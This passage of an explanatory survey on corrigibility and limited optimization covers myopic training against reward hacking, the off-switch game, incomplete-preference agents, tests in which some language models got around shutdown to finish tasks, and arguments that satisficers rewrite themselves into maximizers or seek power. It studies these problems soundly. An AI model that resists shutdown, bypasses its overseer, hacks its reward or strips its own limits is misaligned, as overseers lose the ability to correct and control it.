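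Heath tried replacing the perfect approval in the camera grid with a learned version. Two simple statistical models predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to the cheat, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent from this training never cheated in the tests, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. An agent that usually fails at the task also has little chance to cheat, as Heath points out. The result therefore says little about safety, but it does suggest that useful approval may be hard to learn. (Heath reran the simpler version of the original experiment, but took the figures for the neural-network version from the published data.)

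### Cheats and strategies beyond its reach

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step cheats are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, so being left with only the one-step cheats is progress.

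The argument depends on the size of a step, which designers choose. A step might be a single message or a single request to a website. But if a step is an hour of work before anyone evaluates the agent, then an agent limited to one-step plans can still make a plan that takes an hour. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step. For a very capable agent this could be a severe restriction, and they don't know how small the steps would have to be.

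The method also gives up good strategies that people can't recognize in advance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game looked like a mistake to top players until they saw how the game developed. A human overseer wouldn't have approved it. Rejecting such moves in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the objective has flaws, an overseer may be unable to tell whether an incomprehensible move is brilliant or a cheat.

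For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheats people could still mostly detect and correct. They thought it might be necessary sooner where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor is unreliable. They compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since both can select for whatever survives. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe MONA as a way to remove the incentive for multi-step cheats that an overseer can't detect. But they say that most of their team's oversight work now goes into debate, a method meant to strengthen the overseer by having AI systems argue against each other.

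### When a short horizon improves performance

Looking less far ahead can produce better plans, even with a perfect objective. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that this can happen when an agent has to estimate its model of the world from data. A longer horizon gives the agent more possible plans to compare, which makes the optimizer's curse worse.

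An agent with two options at each step has 8 possible sequences of actions over three steps, 1,024 over ten steps and about a million over twenty. Suppose all the sequences are equally good, and the agent's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking sequence will seem about 14 points too good with 8 sequences, 32 with 1,024 and 49 with a million. In reality, plans that share steps also share errors, which slows this growth, but errors in predicting each step build up over a long plan.

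If the horizon is too short, the agent ignores real consequences that come later. Choosing a horizon therefore involves the same trade-off between bias and variance that favors simple rules when data are scarce. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies this trade-off and finds support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent can observe only part of its situation. As an agent gathers more data, its model improves and the best horizon gets longer. With an accurate model, shortening the horizon can reduce reward but cannot increase it. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of a task that limit this loss.

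Planning further ahead can also worsen performance in recent systems. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in each task. Extending the horizon from its usual 6 steps to 20 reduced performance in three of the tasks, by between 8.8% and 85.8%, even though planning took more than three times as long. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that every language model tested made less accurate plans when it had to predict the next three steps instead of just the next one.

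These findings concern errors in the agent's model, whereas MONA addresses errors in its objective. As models improve, developers who chose a short horizon for better performance will want to lengthen it. But the safety argument for keeping it short gets stronger, because an accurate model also helps an agent cheat.

### Whether myopic training produces myopic agents

Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training is expensive and has no clear safety benefit. Ngo distinguished myopic training, which concerns what developers reward, from myopic thinking, which concerns how the agent chooses. An overseer who approves of steps because they will bring benefits years later trains the agent to identify such steps, and an agent that does this well has learned to plan years ahead.

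Ngo supported this with a mathematical equivalence. Suppose an overseer gives approval M(s, a) to action a in situation s. An agent that always picks the action with the most approval will behave in the same way as an ordinary long-horizon agent with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose γ = 1, an action has an approval of 10, and the best action in the next situation has an approval of 8. The reward for the first action is then 10 − 8 = 2, and the long-horizon agent expects 8 more from what follows, so it also values the action at 10. On this view, the short horizon by itself can't be what makes an agent safe.

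The equivalence is correct, and a theorem in the MONA paper suggests the same conclusion. If approval perfectly predicts the best total reward an agent can still get, a MONA agent maximizes that reward, which would include exploiting any flaws in it. So MONA protects people only to the extent that the overseer approves of what people want rather than whatever will score highly. But developers who use approval in ordinary training add up the approvals from every step, without subtracting the next step's approval as Ngo's formula requires. This rewards an agent for reaching situations where approval is easy to get. The difference matters in practice, because in the MONA experiments the same feedback led to cheating under ordinary training but not under myopic training.

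Ngo also doubted that myopic training prevents an agent from manipulating its overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her to reward the paragraph that leads to it. If she can't imagine it in that much detail, she may also be unable to train an agent to do complicated work, such as designing a rocket in which every bolt matters.

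Supporters of myopic training generally accept that it needn't produce myopic thinking, but they reply mainly that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points did so because its reward was slightly wrong. A person judging each turn would have stopped approving after the first lap. Supporters add that an overseer can be more capable than the agent, for example by working slowly with AI assistance while the agent has to act fast.

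Ngo answered that an attentive person could have penalized the boat under ordinary training too. He thought the hard cases are those where an agent finds strategies its overseer wouldn't have thought of. Judging these strategies means predicting their results, which is much harder than waiting to see them. For example, someone judging an email could wait for the reply before deciding whether the email was good.

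In the loan experiment, approval based on results brought the cheating back, which is evidence against waiting to see results before approving a step. Ngo has the stronger case on how much performance would be lost. In all three MONA experiments, the overseer's feedback was good enough to teach the task, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work when people can't tell which steps are useful.

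An agent might also have long-term aims that its myopic training didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may cheat in ways that reinforcement learning never rewarded. MONA removes one incentive for such behaviour but leaves in place any aims the model acquired elsewhere.

Even an agent that cares only about its immediate reward might cooperate with agents in other training episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. The first ends the episode and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from it but gives 10 points to the agent in the previous episode. If every agent in a long series presses the second button, each gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, except the last, which loses 1. An agent that expects the next one to reason as it does may therefore press the second button, even though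 its own press benefits only its predecessor, but one that treats the others' choices as fixed will press the first.

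## The case for agents that are unsure what is wanted

A short horizon removes one reason to cheat, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to let people correct it. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, try to supply that reason by designing an agent whose objective is to do what a person wants, though it is uncertain exactly what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, she probably knows something about her wishes that the agent doesn't, so letting her press it serves those wishes better than resisting.

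An agent that is sure of its objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the argument into a small game. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, which may be negative, but the agent has only a set of probabilities for it. The agent moves first and has three choices:

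- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If she allows it, the result is U, and if she switches the agent off, the result is 0.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. The agent's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

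Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone, and its designers didn't have to program it to do so.

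The gain comes entirely from the information in her decision. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

### How certainty and human error erode deference

People also press switches by mistake. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 as long as she errs less than 40% of the time.

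If the agent becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.5. Waiting now stops paying once she errs 5% of the time. In this example the limit always equals the agent's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad:

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
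|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Unjustified confidence has this effect too. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.999 will overrule a person who is right 99% of the time.

An agent is sometimes right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell's team imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler might press the off switch for no reason. But in the off-switch game, the only difference between the toddler and a worried engineer is the agent's estimate of how often each is wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error, and deference still depends on how much the agent trusts its own decision and how much it trusts the person's.

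Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she errs 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 points and 45% of the time when they are 1 point. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

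Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if corrections came at random. With a person who makes no mistakes and μ = 2, the net gain is 3.91 − 0.84 = 3.07 when σ is 10, but 0.48 − 0.32, or about 0.17, when σ is 2.

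The small size of these gains matters because the game has no penalty for asking. An agent that is 95% sure gains at most half a point by waiting, so it has no reason to ask if the delay loses it more than that.

Designers might respond by making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell's team found that this makes the agent more deferential but less useful, especially when it has many options. An assistant that ignored most of what it had learned about its owner would pick almost at random among ten plans, and the owner would have to reject most of its proposals. The agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, but its reason to defer may then be weak.

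### Learning to do without the switch

The agent waits because the person knows something that it doesn't. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that the agent loses this reason to wait once it has learned all it can about what people want, because another human decision then gives it no new information. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that foresees this point may also resist shutdown earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

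Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting for her decision is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the agent could disable the switch and study her until its own error rate was 5%, deciding for itself would be worth 5.5.

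Defenders reply that the agent is right to stop deferring if it knows better than the person it works for which actions serve her wishes, because switching it off would then be a mistake by her own standards. On this view, an agent defers less only as people need it to defer less.

The reply assumes that the agent can learn the truth, and some starting beliefs make that impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its choice of colour, but their horror at the paperclips would not change its plan, because every goal it considers possible involves making them.

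Defenders can fairly blame those starting beliefs, the agent's prior, rather than learning itself. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and they might get the prior wrong. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while if agents still have much to learn, or if researchers keep improving the prior as agents become more capable.

### A reversed sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can make an agent's prior fail. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and a correctly programmed agent listens to her. But in 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action.

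The faulty agent is still uncertain, but both values it considers possible are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. One time in 20 the agent is faulty and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown option doesn't help, because the agent sees no reason to use it.

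Carey then hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command. The person orders the safe action and shuts the agent down if it starts on the risky one. Her payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the agent can find a route on which the switch doesn't work, because the faulty agent will take it.

Designers could also give the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. Carey argues persuasively that shutdown should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on an entire prior being correct. His argument means that uncertainty can't replace a working switch, though it is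 still useful for everyday misunderstandings.

### Bad orders and private information

A person who supervises an agent for months will give it some poor orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. They prove that, if the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the first. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the right one. Otherwise it obeys less often as it learns what she wants, until it follows only the right orders.

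If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes speed and thoroughness but not noise. When its owner tells it to use the slow, quiet brush at night, the robot sees the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli's team suggest giving it a model with too many considerations rather than too few.

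They also recommend a cruder way to infer preferences: picking whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. With suitable limits on the size of the estimates, a robot using this method obeys its first order whenever some preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. It also acts the same whether or not it is right about how often the person makes mistakes. If its estimates favor disobeying a first order, this is a sign that its model is missing something, and it can become more obedient. The theoretically best robot has none of these safeguards, so designers who expect errors in the model have a reason to prefer the cruder one.

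People may also know less than the agent about the situation, even if they understand their own wishes perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an agent with some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

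| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The agent therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both want the same result.

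If the agent could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial measures are less predictable. Giving the person more information, giving the agent less, or opening a limited channel between them can each make the best agent defer less often. Bypassing her does no harm in this game because the agent has the right goal. If its goal were slightly wrong, bypassing her would remove her chance to notice the error.

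### Acting on the worst plausible model

Uncertainty about the world can also restrain an agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many models of the world and acts as though one of the worst were true. It lists its models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs. If V(π, ν) is the expected reward of plan π in model ν, it then chooses

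the π that maximizes min V(π, ν), where the minimum is over the models it kept

Suppose a trading agent has two plans and three models of the market, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Probability | Bold plan | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices react slowly to large sales | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Prices react quickly | 15% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The price data are wrong | 5% | 0 | 0.4 |

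A maximizer takes the bold plan because its expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.575 for the ordinary plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 keeps the first two models and compares each plan's worst case under them. The worst case is 0.2 for the bold plan and 0.5 for the ordinary plan, so the agent takes the ordinary plan. With β = 0.5, it would keep only the first model and choose the bold plan.

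An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

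Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent's beliefs include a model that matches reality until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can count against this model before the event. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps it, so any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event by its own choice is at least

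1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster. The designers don't have to describe the event or even have thought of it. Disabling the off switch for the first time could be one such event.

This protection has serious drawbacks. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and an agent that pessimistic will defer to its mentor for a very long time. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because it raises the probability of accurate models. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually matches the mentor, but they can't say how long this takes. The calculation is also intractable for any rich set of models, and the proof requires the set to include the true model. Finally, the theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters. An agent that never causes anything unprecedented won't be the first to cure a disease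 unless its mentor takes the decisive step.

### Training against an adversary

Another way to guard against the worst case is to build it into the training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply the rule by which the delivery robot chose the hill road over the tunnel. Training looks for the policy with the smallest worst regret:

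min over π of max over θ of [max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)]

where V(π, θ) is the score of policy π in situation θ, and π′ ranges over all policies. An adversary picks the situations, always looking for those where the agent falls furthest short.

The aim is to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching some cheese, which is almost always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss, and the mouse will fail badly in mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere. An adversary choosing the training mazes would show it mostly mazes of that kind. Abdel Sadek's team proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is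 within a small margin of the minimum, its score is within the same margin of the best score on any mixture of mazes.

They tested this on three maze tasks. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total in two tasks and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method taught the right goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing. Training with the most flexible adversary, when it was given the exact regrets, taught the right goal in all three tasks even if only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

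Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in every maze. With realistic estimates of regret, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. An adversary also can't use revealing situations that it never encounters and can't construct.

The method is a poor defence against a flawed objective because it needs a reward that is trustworthy even in rare situations. If the reward is the account balance, a trading agent that passes up a profitable crash has high regret. The adversary would keep presenting such opportunities until the agent learned to take them.

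### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes limiting what the agent prefers instead of what it believes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind this idea. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that the agent cares about tampering with a shutdown button only for its results. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

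Thornley's agent has no such preference. It compares outcomes only when they last equally long, so it prefers six coins to five in a ten-minute run but has no preference between either of these and any five-minute run. This is different from rating the runs as equally good, because then one more coin in the longer run would make the agent prefer it. The agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options, so it still has no preference after the coin is added.

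Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds in 2026. The agent moves around collecting coins, and it can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training reward is designed to make the agent vary the length of its games while still collecting coins. The researchers scored the result on two measures, where P(l) is the probability that a game has length l:

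Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected at length l / most coins possible at length l)

If a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time has a neutrality of 1. An agent that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

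Thorstad objects that the second measure, usefulness, misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long game. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two, whereas a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If 100 coins were available in the long game, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still have a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares this agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. Both ignore how their choice affects which outcome they get.

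Cullen's team accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. How much the difference matters depends on who decides when a job ends. If people decide, an agent that doesn't try to get more time loses little usefulness. But a delivery robot has to recharge its own battery, and it has no reason to do so if it has no preference between a short run and a long one.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows a need for such agents, because the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once asked, either because the request suggests that something is wrong or because the agent cares about people's wishes. This is close to Russell and Hadfield-Menell's argument, and Carey's reversed sign is a case where it fails. Thorstad answers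 that anyone who expects such failures to end in catastrophe has to argue for that separately.

The two proposals do address the same problem. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) derives that agents have an incentive to weaken human control if they treat their goals as settled. The incentive reverses for agents that are uncertain in the right way, and the derivation doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

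### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe agents need several of these features together. They prove that, if people are only roughly rational, an agent will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want instead of relying on a single best guess.

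In their argument the person has incomplete preferences, whereas in Thornley's proposal the agent does. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick the first answer one day and the second the next. This makes her look unreliable to the agent, so it defers to her less. Letting her decline to choose would remove this misleading evidence of unreliability.

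For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues rely on priority instead of uncertainty. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it, and any other finite number has the same weakness. They therefore rank obedience above everything else. The agent first compares its options by whether they respect the command, and considers the task only to break ties. ("Non-Archimedean" is the mathematical term for values so far apart that no quantity of the lesser can add up to the greater.)

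This absolute ranking prevents a big enough task from outweighing obedience, but it gives odd results when nothing is certain. An agent that applied it to probabilities would give up an entire day's work to raise the chance of obedience by one in a billion. The ranking also has to depend on whether the person has given the command, and Benavoli's team say this dependence is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Programmers would probably have to build it in directly, as with Carey's small verified module.

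### How language models respond to shutdown

Nobody has built a leading language model around any of these rules, but researchers have tested whether existing models accept shutdown. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on models from 2025, which both Thorstad and Benavoli's team discuss, some of the most capable models often got around a shutdown to finish a task. Telling the models plainly to allow shutdown greatly reduced this in most cases, but didn't eliminate it in every model. Where the instruction appeared also mattered. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that spelling out what to do or why the shutdown was happening eliminated the resistance in the models they examined.

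Thorstad reads this mainly as confusion about instructions. The models had a task to finish and no sign that anyone cared more about the shutdown than about the task, and nothing harmful depended on the outcome. This seems the most natural reading and fits the off-switch argument reasonably well, since the models deferred more when they had clearer information about what people wanted. But a model that simply follows the most explicit instruction would behave the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how sure a model is of its user's wishes while keeping the shutdown instruction the same.

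## The case that limited agents shed their limits or still seek power

All the limits described so far are part of an agent's design, which a capable agent may be able to change. It may also be able to build another agent that lacks the limit. Critics argue that it would often have no reason not to do either. They also argue that an agent that keeps its limit may still tend to gain power and avoid shutdown, because an agent can reach most goals more easily if it is still running.

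### From satisficer to maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because that gives an expected total of 9. His argument rests on an inequality:

E(U with a maximizer at work) ≥ E(U with a satisficer at work)

Here U is the agent's score and E is its expected value. Whenever the satisficer and the maximizer would choose differently, the maximizer takes the option with the higher expected score. So if any plan meets the target, a maximizer with the same abilities will find one at least as good. The satisficer can therefore rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the planning to the new version, which is easier if planning is hard and rewriting is simple.

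The inequality can fail if other people penalize maximizers. If an exchange bans trading agents that have no limits, for example, an agent that removes its own limit may earn nothing.

A commenter on the post described a game show in which a satisficer's expected total meets its target only if it rewrites itself as a maximizer before a coin toss. The target is 9 paperclips. If the agent loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it refuses those, it gets 10. A satisficer that wins will accept the 9, since they meet its target, so its expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target.

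An agent that committed to a whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the first prize, and would reach 9 without rewriting anything. But it would then be acting as a maximizer would. If the score were instead capped so that 10 paperclips were worth no more than 9, both versions of the agent would expect 8.5, and neither would have a reason to change. But an agent with a capped score is already a maximizer, like the one that keeps taking precautions over its pink car.

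Other commenters suggested a target band, such as between 8 and 11 paperclips. An agent with this goal has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot the band. An aspiration-based agent with an exact target has the same reason. But the agent with a band might still build something that maximizes the chance of landing in it. Requiring the agent never to let its expected score fall below the target doesn't help either. Once it reached the target, it could comply by cutting off its own observations, so that no new evidence could lower its expected score.

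Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers ban every variant of this move. That conclusion seems too strong for easy tasks. If spraying one car meets the threshold, the satisficer has no more reason to rewrite itself than to leave itself alone. Its behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. The argument is much stronger when the target is hard to reach, because the agent may fall short unless it removes its limit.

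### Accepting a limit and insisting on it

Yudkowsky distinguishes between an agent that approves of its own way of deciding and one that approves only of that way. A satisficer designing a successor will accept another satisficer, but it will also accept a maximizer if the result meets its threshold. The satisficer therefore lacks reflective stability, meaning that it wouldn't reliably choose to keep its own way of deciding.

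An agent is most likely to lose its limit if it goes through many revisions. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of replacing a "good enough" step with a "best" step. The replacement could be as small as taking the first item on a ranked list instead of a random item near the top. After 50 revisions, the chance that the limit has survived is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The agent is also unlikely to restore the limit, because a maximizer would see that doing so lowers its expected score.

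Maximizers have theoretical problems with their successors too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses how an agent can trust a future version of itself whose decisions it can't predict in detail. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning can run into logical contradictions. One that trusts its successor for no reason may put off a task forever, always expecting the later version to do it. The results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. They show that, in some settings, a satisficer can safely hand over to another satisficer, but this doesn't give it a reason to prefer a satisficer as its successor.

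### Hiring a stronger optimizer

An agent that can't edit its own code may still be able to delegate to a program without its limits. A trading agent that needs to earn $1,000 a day could rent a program that maximizes profit and let it run. This plan would meet the agent's threshold without changing its code. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought delegation was a more serious problem than self-editing, since the rented program may go on gathering resources after the agent has met its threshold.

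Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent building a successor and changing itself, because its future self is just another part of the world that its actions affect. A rule against self-modification would therefore have to cover the programs the agent writes, the services it rents and perhaps the people it persuades.

A rule against building other optimizers is hard to write, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and a ban on anything that optimizes would exclude much harmless equipment. Yudkowsky would instead count a helper's optimization against the agent's own limit, so an agent that did very little work itself but started a maximizer would not count as a mild optimizer. Nobody has a practical way to count optimization this way.

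Short horizons give some protection here. A myopic agent may be able to start a long-running helper in a single step, but it gains nothing from what the helper earns later, so it would start one only if the immediate reward or the overseer's approval favoured doing so.

### Whether a quantilizer would stay a quantilizer

Yudkowsky thinks that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to replace itself with a maximizer or build a stronger optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a quantilizer would keep its limit, because it has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

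Both can be right, depending on the base distribution. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has to design its successor, and its base distribution describes what human engineers would do. If one engineer in 10,000 would replace the random draw with a search for the highest score, the 1/q bound means the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, which supports Yudkowsky.

But if one engineer in ten would make the replacement, the same bound is 100%. A successor without the random draw would have a higher expected proxy score, so these designs may well fill the top tenth of the ranking. The quantilizer would then remove its limit every time. This is a realistic worry because engineers often program systems to choose the highest-scoring option. Delegation raises the same difficulty, since a base distribution drawn from current practice will contain more plans that start an optimizer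 as more traders hand their work to AI agents.

The quantilizer's guarantee thus makes self-replacement unlikely if it is rare in the base distribution, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its limit. Designers could remove from the base distribution every plan that builds or changes an optimizer, but they would first have to recognize such plans.

### Why a limited agent might still avoid shutdown

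An agent that keeps its limit forever may still seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result from optimal agents to satisficers, some quantilizers and many other kinds of agent.

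The main example is Pac-Man, who can go left and die at once, or go right and then choose between a cherry and an apple. A household robot has the same choices if it can accept a shutdown, or stay on and then either make coffee or fetch the post. Suppose its goal scores one of the three end states (off, coffee made, post fetched) at 10, another at 5 and the last at 0. There are six ways to assign these scores, and being off gets each score in two of them.

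The table shows the chance that the robot stays on. The satisficer picks at random among end states that score at least 3, and the quantilizer's base distribution gives all three end states equal probability.

| Score for being off | Maximizer | Satisficer | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all six goals | 67% | 67% | 67% |

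The averages are equal because all of these rules depend only on the scores. Over the six goals, every end state gets every score equally often, so each rule picks each end state a third of the time on average. Two of the three end states require the robot to stay on, so it stays on two-thirds of the time on average under every rule. If 99 out of 100 end states required it to stay on, the average would be 99% for every rule, including one that always picked the lowest score.

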